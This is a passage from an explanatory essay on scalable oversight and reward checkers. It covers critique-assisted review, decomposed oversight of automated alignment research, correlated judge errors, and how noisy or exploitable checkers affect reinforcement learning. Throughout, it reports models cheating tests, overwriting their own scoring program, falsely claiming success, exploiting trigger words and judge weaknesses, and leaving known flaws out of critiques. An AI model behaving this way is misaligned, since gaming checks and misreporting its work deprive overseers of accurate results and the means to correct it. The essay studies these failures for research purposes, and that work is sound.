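People with help found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain. The helpers didn't simply talk people into bad complaints, since the people who wrote the misleading answers considered 71% of the assisted complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. People with help took slightly longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down. On the quantitative view, this is the kind of gain to look for, an improvement in quality for similar effort.

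Still, the assisted judges missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional problems they found were minor. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model could detect flaws that it left out of its criticisms. They had the model choose the better of two answers, using either its estimate of whether each answer was flawed or human ratings of how serious the model's written criticisms were. Using the estimates led to better choices, and they found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. A judge who relies on such a model can therefore get accurate criticisms that omit the most serious flaw.

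OpenAI later tried the method on code, where hidden tests could show whether the human judges were right. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes a critic model trained on answers into which people had inserted bugs. The critic by itself became much better at finding such bugs. The researchers then asked people to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. People did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Leike called the verdict a "resounding 'maybe'".

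In another experiment from the same talk, the researchers tried to make a model's work easier to judge. They trained it to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that would convince a small verifier, while a second model tried to get wrong solutions past the same verifier. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers rewarded the solver only for correct answers, people became less accurate. Training on a checker's scores may therefore make a model's work harder to oversee, even in mathematics. But the more legible solver performed well below what the model could have achieved on the problems.

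Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give a more recent version of the idea, for tasks that span several specialisms. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. For a multiple-choice question with *K* options, Yin and colleagues assign each option to a specialist, pick one specialist at random, and ask only whether that option is the answer. If the specialist says no, the question has one option that is known to be wrong. Let *q* be the share of such questions on which an AI system avoids the excluded option. The estimate of its accuracy is then

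$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A wrong answer falls on the excluded option only one time in three, so choosing that option 10% of the time implies that 30% of the answers are wrong. Matching the precision of an estimate based on known answers takes more of these weaker judgements, almost four times as many at 70% accuracy.

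Here the parts are easier than the whole, and the rule for combining them is exact as long as the specialists don't exclude correct answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automated search for better AI systems, and report that performance improved. However, the method needs a fixed list of options, and it measures a system's average accuracy without identifying which answers are right. It could help someone choose a model for medical questions, but the woman with low iron couldn't use it to decide whether to trust her review.

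### Hard fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who worked on recursive reward modelling and on both the book and the critique experiments, gives a more recent assessment in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He writes that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning don't help with them.

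If he is right, the disappointing results may be due more to the available tests than to decomposition. To measure whether an overseer has improved, researchers need cases where they already trust the verdict, and people may have reached many of those verdicts at a glance. Splitting a question into parts wouldn't help much with such judgements. This explanation would also mean that the team hasn't yet tested its methods on the tasks they are meant for, so it gives the second position little support.

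Leike is nonetheless optimistic about automating alignment research, a hard fuzzy task, because he thinks researchers can work around much of the fuzziness. Some of the work already has a usable measure of progress. For example, one model can try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. For other work, he suggests writing a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to apply, and refining it until models can no longer game it easily. For research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, developers could collect examples of good judgement to train on. They could also let models try many ideas, including poor ones, then filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

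Several of these suggestions divide the work as the second position does, using measurement wherever possible. Someone still has to judge which findings are interesting enough to repeat and whether the experiments were well designed, since repeating an experiment can expose a fluke but not a design flaw. Leike replies that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, so automating the engineering would help enormously even if people still made those decisions. That fraction would presumably grow as models took over the rest of the work.

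## The case that decomposition fails on the tasks that need it

The critics of decomposition use alignment research as their main example, because some researchers hope to hand much of it to AI agents. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, agents and human researchers together study whether the next model is safe. If the evidence is good enough, developers release that model, which then helps study its successor. People do a smaller share of the work each round. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming.

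Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the plan fails because agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model.

They consider two remedies. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill to generalise. The other is decomposed oversight, but they object that some parts can stay fuzzy and that errors in the verdicts can be correlated.

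### Why reviewers would miss the errors

Human research contains mistakes too, so the argument depends on mistakes by AI agents being harder to find. One reason to expect this is that they may not look like human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model under test might see the name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer may not think to check it.

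Training agents for reviewers' approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also produce research quickly, which pressures reviewers to read it quickly. Eventually agents may design their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect all later work that used it as a target.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two developers as evidence that current models already misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims success in 29% of samples. These figures show that errors are common, but not that they go undetected. The developers could count the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible.

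### Parts that still need judgement

Suppose a safety assessment relies on an experiment with a model organism, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it. The researchers trained a small model to pursue a hidden goal, and their detector found the goal in 95% of trials. A decomposed overseer can ask whether the code does what the paper describes, whether the researchers tested the detector on new examples, and whether the 95% figure is correct. A program or a careful non-expert could answer most of these questions.

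The overseer also has to decide how far the result applies to the new model, whose hidden goal, if it has one, would have arisen in some other way. Bowkis and colleagues use a question like this as their example of a part that stays fuzzy. If the judge answers it wrongly, every assessment that cites the experiment may be wrong too.

Splitting the question again helps only a little. An overseer could ask whether the two models are similar in size, training, and how long they have had the goal. Each of these questions is easier to answer, but someone still has to decide which similarities matter. In the review of iron supplements, the last question was also left to an expert, who could draw on trials that recorded how patients fared. Nobody has a comparable record of how well model organisms predict scheming.

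Bowkis and colleagues say that the 2018 proposals assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. This is a little unfair to iterated amplification, which required only that the answers to subquestions help somewhat. But even under that weaker requirement, if judges consistently overrate model organisms, a model trained on the combined answers will learn to overrate them too.

Developers could also try to improve the judges by selecting and training them more carefully, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, or using structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect that these measures won't be enough, because human judgement has limits that better procedures can't remove.

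### Judges who lack the expertise

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith imagines giving a new piece of string theory to a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He thinks the workers, who know nothing about the subject, would be poorly placed to evaluate it even if somebody split the evaluation into many small tasks and AIs debated the relevant points in front of them. Expert string theorists might be in the same position if an AI produced superhuman string theory.

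This is an intuition, not an experimental result, but it identifies a real limit. Splitting a task gives each judge less to read, but each judge may still need to understand just as much. A judge who knows no physics can check a line of algebra but can't tell whether it describes anything physical.

Carlsmith points out, however, that researchers at first need to evaluate only work as good as that of the best human experts. He thinks this is substantially easier than evaluating superhuman work. That would help in the early rounds of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues discuss. In later rounds, the agents become more capable and their experiments more elaborate, so the work gets harder to judge.

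Carlsmith also explains why human review might work for colleagues and fail for AI agents of equal ability. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines where it came from. To decide whether to trust a string theory textbook, a reader could try to follow its claims, or could look at the professors' reputation and the peer review. (Process supervision in Ought's sense is different, since it judges the steps of the work.)

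People usually combine examining an output with evidence about the process that produced it. For example, a manager may be able to find an employee's accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones, which is good enough if the manager has reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding any. Such reasons are harder to find for an AI agent, so people have to examine its output more thoroughly. Decomposition and debate are both ways to do this. Where they aren't enough, Carlsmith would rely more on process-focused evidence, such as studies of how a model behaves outside the areas where people can check it, or tools that reveal what it is trying to do.

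### Ten papers that share an assumption

The objection about correlated errors would hold even if every part were easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate it with ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. They attach no numbers to the example, but suppose an overseer starts from even odds and correctly judges that each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is.

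If the papers are independent, the overseer can multiply the odds:

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

The chance that the model is scheming is then below 0.002%. But all ten papers may rest on the same assumption. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, that assumption is the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to play. The ten papers then provide no more evidence than one, so the odds that the model is safe are only 3 to 1, and the chance that it is scheming is 25%. The overseer judged every paper correctly but still got the total disastrously wrong by multiplying the odds as if the papers were independent.

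Real papers would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that a model that isn't scheming always gets a favourable result and a scheming model gets one a third of the time, so each paper again counts 3 to 1 in favour of "not scheming". Suppose also that the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model passes every test. A scheming model then has about a 10% chance of getting a favourable result in all ten papers. Together the papers favour "not scheming" by about 10 to 1, which gives a 91% probability that the model isn't scheming. A hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change this figure, but a good test of the assumption could change it a lot.

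Decomposition can hide problems that only show up across several pieces of the work. If ten judges read one paper each, none of them sees that all ten papers make the same assumption, though someone who read the whole set might notice. The overseer could add a question about what the papers have in common, but somebody would then have to estimate how likely the shared assumption is to be false, which is another fuzzy judgement.

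Some of these links are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals. Others are harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training (gradient hacking), every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

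Debate in its original form doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the whole follows from the parts by deduction. In the prime-counting example, a false total always gave the opponent a false figure to attack, but here no paper contains a false figure. An opponent could attack the claim that the papers are independent, but the judge would still have to decide how dependent they are.

An overseer also can't just be cautious and assume that all the evidence overlaps completely, because with papers like these the estimate would never rise above 75%, however much good research people did. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, the overseer has to trust its choice.

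Forecasters also face this problem, as do engineers who argue that a system is safe. Some engineers use Bayesian belief networks, which record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, but a network can include only the links that someone has thought of.

### How correlated the judges are

The judges' own errors may be correlated too, and researchers can measure this where they know the right answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten language-model judges to choose the better of two responses. The ten judges were five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two kinds of prompt. On 1,133 pairs with trusted labels, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

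$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 estimate an average about as precisely as 3.5 independent judges would. The 3.5 figure does not measure how often the panel's majority is right.

More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. Hossain and colleagues tested a panel of three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs. The judges were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a single judge, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

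*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and that harder questions explain little of the increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing judges from different companies may help less than this last result suggests. On the same 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

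Adding weaker judges made the errors more varied. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the panel of three. More independent evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict if some of it comes from worse judges.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. This is sensible for comparing chatbot responses, but an overseer of safety assessments has no such set, because nobody knows which past assessments of very capable models were right. A low measured correlation may not be reassuring either. When errors were concentrated in a few judges, the correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

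### Judgement calls inside crisp tasks

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper on automated alignment, made a further objection in a comment on *Alignment is not solved*. Leike had suggested ways to work around the fuzzy parts of research, but these work only if an overseer can find those parts. Pfau replied that the whole research process involves fuzzy judgement. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides how to structure it, what to plot, and which patterns look interesting enough to mention. Writing code is usually a crisp task, but a long piece of work contains dozens of these decisions, too many for anyone to check them all.

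Pfau also argued that science doesn't depend on individual researchers having excellent judgement, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research in a field, much of this protection against error would disappear.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research but people still evaluate the important results. When they find a recurring error, they can change the models' instructions to avoid it. He thinks most of the many small decisions arguably don't matter much. But he also called making models better at fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of automated alignment.

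Leike is probably right that most of the decisions are harmless. If a project contains 500 of them and only ten could change its conclusion, an expert could check those ten in an afternoon, but would first have to know which ten they are. Naming a file seems harmless, yet the name `scheming_test.py` could invalidate the whole evaluation. Human review of important results has a similar weakness, because reviewers can't assess a warning sign that an agent decided not to mention.

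Some evidence supports Leike's view on the measurable part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can detect. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, it cautions that its results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

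### Research taste that nobody can put into words

Pfau also doubted that models would keep learning good judgement. He argued that as they move beyond what people can do, there will be less human work to anchor their judgement, and training will rely more on preferences, which are a weaker signal. Leike replied that automating research at a human level doesn't require models to generalise far beyond human ability, because developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same work. It isn't clear how to go much further, but he would leave that problem to the automated researchers.

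Pfau answered that he was more concerned about models becoming too good in ways people can't follow. Continually training them to match human judgement might then make them unacceptably worse. His example was research taste. He wrote that a new doctoral student mostly does explicit calculations and experiments suggested by earlier work, while an established researcher has a strong sense of what will be useful and often can't explain it. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop this sense much faster than a person. Developers would then have to let the model direct research using a taste that nobody understands, or give up much of its productivity.

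Decomposed oversight is hard to apply when an agent's recommendation rests only on a well-trained hunch. If an agent recommends a line of research because two earlier results conflict, the overseer can check both results and whether they really conflict. With a hunch, there is no argument to divide, and if the overseer asks for reasons, the agent may give ones that had nothing to do with its choice.

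An experiment outside AI safety supports Leike's point about learning from researchers' own judgements. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested how well models judge pitches for management research from four tiers of quality. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance. Training models on journals' publication decisions gave them judgement the leading models lacked, although nobody had written down what makes a pitch good.

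A model can learn taste that people can't articulate, but this doesn't make the taste easier to oversee. If editors share a prejudice, a model trained on their decisions is likely to learn it. Anthropic's benchmark for safety proposals has a related limit. It measures whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers, so a model with better taste than the researchers could get a lower score.

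### What the critics concede and propose

Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, even if some parts remain fuzzy. They leave open how often this is true of alignment research. Their objection about correlated errors is firmer, since they consider existing protocols unsuitable for overall safety assessments until someone finds a better way to combine the verdicts.

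Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how much decomposition helps on tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. An experiment could give groups of non-experts different kinds of help and measure how close each group comes to the expert's verdict. Researchers could also use projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that they know the outcome but the model hasn't seen it.

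Another proposal is to test how well agents predict sets of correlated events, such as election results in neighbouring districts. If polls overestimate a party in one district, they probably overestimate it in the neighbouring ones too, so a forecaster who treats ten districts as independent will be far too confident about the total. Researchers could use such tests to develop protocols that combine uncertain verdicts properly.

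Another proposal, called compactification, would reduce the amount of evidence to combine. An agent would periodically replace a large body of papers with a few new pieces of research designed to preserve what the papers had established. Its score would be how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new pieces alone. People could check a few pieces much more carefully than hundreds of papers. But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, so a false assumption they all share could pass into the shorter version. Reviewers would be more likely to notice it there, but the score would give the agent no incentive to point it out.

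Finally, they propose exercises in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find the errors with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of error get past different methods of review. It would reveal less about mistakes that agents make unprompted, particularly those no human researcher would think to plant.

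## How often checkers for mathematics and code are wrong

The case for relying on checkers depends on their verdicts being almost always right. A checker can err by accepting a bad answer (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative).

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each error from MATH-500, the competition problems on which R1-Zero scored 95.9%. One problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has a 1/5 chance of having it. The model answered 0.028672, and a rule-based checker rejected this because the official answer is written as the equal fraction 448/15625. Another problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model miscopied the problem and then repeatedly printed an empty answer box, but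 a language model acting as judge accepted the response.

### Errors by type of checker

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by two independent researchers, Gupta and Joshi (2026), collects measurements of how often automatic checkers are wrong. In mathematics, most errors by answer matchers are rejections of correct answers. When matchers accept an answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions they recognise as few as 35%. Xu and colleagues, whose audit the survey covers, examined 226,000 responses that a matcher had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The matcher had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% figure covers only rejected responses, so it is not the matcher's overall error rate.

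A matcher's error rate depends heavily on how developers configure it. Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used matchers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Xin also found a matcher that accepts any answer off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Tests for code more often accept bad programs, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Longer test suites can also be wrong. For MBPP, another set of problems, inspection showed that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were faulty.

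For the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan in which an attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The attacker found one on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Because the attacker was searching for such patches, these figures don't measure how often ordinary solutions pass by mistake, and that rate could be far lower.

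Proof assistants are much more reliable about whether a proof establishes its formal statement, though somebody may have formalised the wrong statement.

Some developers use a language model to compare a response with the reference answer, since it can recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form. These judges tend to be too lenient, and some approved a response that consisted only of a colon. When Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:", Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Both models date from 2024, so newer judges may do better, but larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. One reward model for mathematics was too strict instead, accepting only 2.0% of bad answers in a calibration test but rejecting 39.2% of good ones.

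### What random errors do to training

The simplest errors to analyse are random ones, where the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

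GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so this difference determines how much the policy can learn. In the earlier example of eight answers, three of them right, if ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The expected group average is then (3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1) / 8, or 0.3625. A right answer beats this average by 0.4375, compared with 0.625 under a perfect checker, and a wrong answer falls short of it by 0.2625, compared with 0.375. Both gaps are J, or 0.7, times their size under a perfect checker. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale again but not the sign.

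A perfect checker has a J of 1. At 0, a checker's verdict carries no information about whether the answer is right, and below 0, training favours wrong answers. Over a whole training run, Rad and colleagues predict slower learning when J is between 0 and 1, aimless drift at 0, and collapse below 0. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation match these predictions, except that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. At a J of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for a model trained with a perfect checker.

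Cai and colleagues counted the errors of a rule-based checker and a language-model judge on 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The survey gives these counts as percentages, with no false positives and 10.4% false negatives for the rule-based checker, and 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for the judge. These are shares of all 500 answers, while ρ⁺ is a share of the wrong answers and ρ⁻ a share of the right ones. Putting the percentages directly into the formula therefore gives J values that are too high, 0.896 for the rule-based checker and 0.502 for the judge. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was about 52%, so roughly 260 of the answers were right and 240 wrong.

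| | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers rejected | 52 | 81 |
| Bad answers accepted | 0 | 168 |
| J, dividing by all 500 answers | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| J, with 260 right and 240 wrong | 0.80 | −0.01 |

The 260 right answers are an estimate, but whatever the true number, the judge's J can't be above about 0.04 with these counts. The judge's verdicts on this model's answers were almost useless as a training signal, while the rule-based checker kept most of its value.

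Training results only partly fit this. Cai and colleagues trained four models on each kind of reward and averaged each model's scores over six sets of problems. All four did worse with a language-model judge than with a rule-based checker. With the judge, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the table, rose from 25.2% to 29.6% with the judge, compared with 41.1% with the rule-based checker. The judge may have become more accurate as the model stopped producing malformed answers.

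Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, completely random rewards raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0 and shouldn't teach anything. Researchers still disagree about why they helped, but when given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%.

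### Training that survives 40% wrong rewards

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of their training questions, giving right answers nothing and wrong answers full reward. J was therefore 1 on 60% of the questions and −1 on the rest, an average of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. With rewards reversed on 50% of the questions, J averaged 0 and the model learned nothing. A simple explanation is that sound reasoning helps on all the correctly scored questions, while the reversed rewards are spread over many different mistakes.

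This result comes from a Qwen model on MATH-500, so some of the same doubts apply. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran a cleaner test on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They added random false positives or false negatives at rates of 20% and 50%. The errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance.

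Other models are less tolerant of wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with some wrong reference answers. A Llama model learning mathematics and a Qwen model learning puzzles about graphs, a subject rare in its earlier training data, both did worse once at least half of the answers were wrong. The Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Rahman and colleagues made a small Llama model more tolerant by first training it on written-out reasoning, and further training on mathematical text strengthened the effect.

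Noisy rewards can also damage skills unrelated to the training task. Cai and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on school science questions before and after training it on mathematics. It scored 73.9% both before training and after training with correct rewards, but 43.9% after training with noisy rewards.

J is least useful when the checker's errors depend on an answer's format. In another of their experiments, the checker accepted 20% of bad answers in both safe and risky formats. It rejected 5% of good answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones, so J was 0.75 for safe formats and 0.35 for risky ones. The model's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training, even though both values of J were positive and training should therefore have been slower but still useful.

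### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The most damaging errors are false positives that a model can deliberately trigger. Egashira and colleagues studied them using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered a perfect checker so that it also accepted wrong answers if the response contained a chosen word. The models solved about 20% of the problems at the start.

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% after training with the unaltered checker. Final accuracy was 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted any response containing "python".

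Neither word is harmful in itself, but the models did more than add it to their usual answers. With "Certainly", a model began with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it learned to write something like a Python program and make up its output, though the program was never run. For the sum above it gave −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

To predict these results, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, according to a perfect checker, of the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose 20% of all responses are right, so a right response has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of responses containing "Certainly" are right, its conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5, or +0.25, so rewarding the word favours responses that are better than average. If only 5% of responses containing "python"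 are right, its conditional advantage is about −0.38, so rewarding it favours responses that are worse than average.

The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training, because a policy can't learn from something it never produces. The researchers tried many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before causing harm. Rare phrases with a positive one could spread along with the good answers they appeared in, until the checker accepted nearly everything.

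This explains why a low error rate at the start gives so little protection. Suppose 2% of wrong answers contain the trigger. The checker's J is then 0.98, better than the rule-based checker's in the table above. Once every response contains the trigger, the checker accepts them all, and J is 0. Training raises the rate of errors that the policy can exploit, while the rate of random errors stays the same.

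A checker that makes fewer errors can do more damage. In one version of the experiment, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, above or below. Accuracy improved for a while and then leveled off. The researchers then had the checker accept near misses on one side only, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The results got worse, especially for one of the two models, possibly because the reward now pushed its answers consistently too high or too low.

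False negatives are less dangerous in these experiments because a policy earns no reward by triggering them and can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic. The other model learned to insert repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

Judges that nobody has sabotaged also make exploitable errors. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge, 94.26% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment covered by the survey, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Ordinary test suites may be safer. Zhang trained models on MBPP's tests, which accept some incorrect programs. These false positives inflated the training reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 steps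 and didn't affect accuracy on new problems.

### Models that cheat on tests

A policy that can edit files may be able to earn reward more easily by changing the tests. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models the ability to overwrite the program that scored them, and two learned to do so through reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, they first trained six models on examples of another model's work, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

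In a similar experiment by Wu and Tang, a small model's early attempts to cheat failed, and it went back to solving problems. Its later attempts succeeded, and eventually it cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems. This return to cheating was most likely when honest solutions rarely earned a reward, which is worrying for developers who want to train on harder tasks.

Larger models also cheat, at very different rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark on which 13 frontier models exploited the graders of tool-using tasks between 0% and 22.3% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but that rate comes from impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. It is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would cheat on tasks it could solve.

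### Repairing the checker

Developers can fix many of these errors directly. For example, an answer matcher that rejects 0.028672 needs a rule for comparing decimals with fractions. Rajan repaired nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60, using an automated process that ran each repair before accepting it. On the benchmark of tool-using tasks, securing the graders reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering models' completion rate. Such repairs still need checking, since 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote for Rajan's audit rejected the correct patch.

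A second check can recover correct answers that a matcher rejects. Xu and colleagues sent rejected answers to a small language model, which raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. Cai and colleagues sent only about a tenth of the rejected answers, used the results to estimate the false-negative rate, and adjusted the training update for it. Average scores for their four models rose by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based reward alone. Their method assumes that errors don't depend on an answer's content, so it offers no guarantee against errors triggered by particular content, such as the word "python".

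Exploitable errors are harder to repair. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. Another group retrained language-model judges on the phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses seen earlier. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

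The evidence that repairs work is much stronger for accidental errors than for exploitable ones. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Almost all measured error rates come from fixed collections of answers, and some judges get worse as the models they assess improve.

Even so, a decomposed overseer isn't an obvious replacement for a faulty checker, because its judges make mistakes too. About 20% of the human step labels from OpenAI's experiment are wrong, according to the survey. In a VeriGate experiment that used step scores as the main reward, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

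Even a simple overseer could detect some of the worst failures. Anyone who read ten outputs from Zhao and colleagues' model would have seen that it had stopped solving problems. A wrong patch that passes its tests is harder to spot, and it might help to divide the review into smaller questions about what the patch should do and which cases the tests leave out. But if the reviewer finds a missing case, it is usually best to add it to the test suite, where it will apply to every later attempt with almost no extra effort. Errors of this kind are a better reason to audit checkers regularly than to replace them with decomposed overseers.

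## What a correct answer or a passing test leaves unchecked

A checker can give the right verdict and still leave much of what people care about unchecked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof reaches this true conclusion by claiming that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in this range. The polynomial actually equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. If an exam asked for the smallest value of p(x) in this range, a student who believed the faulty proof could answer 0, which is correct, so an answer matcher would accept it.

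To catch the fault, a judge has to read the argument, or somebody has to rewrite it in a formal language for a proof assistant to check. A weak judge may miss the fault, and the formal version may claim something different from the original argument.

### Reasoning that has no effect on the answer

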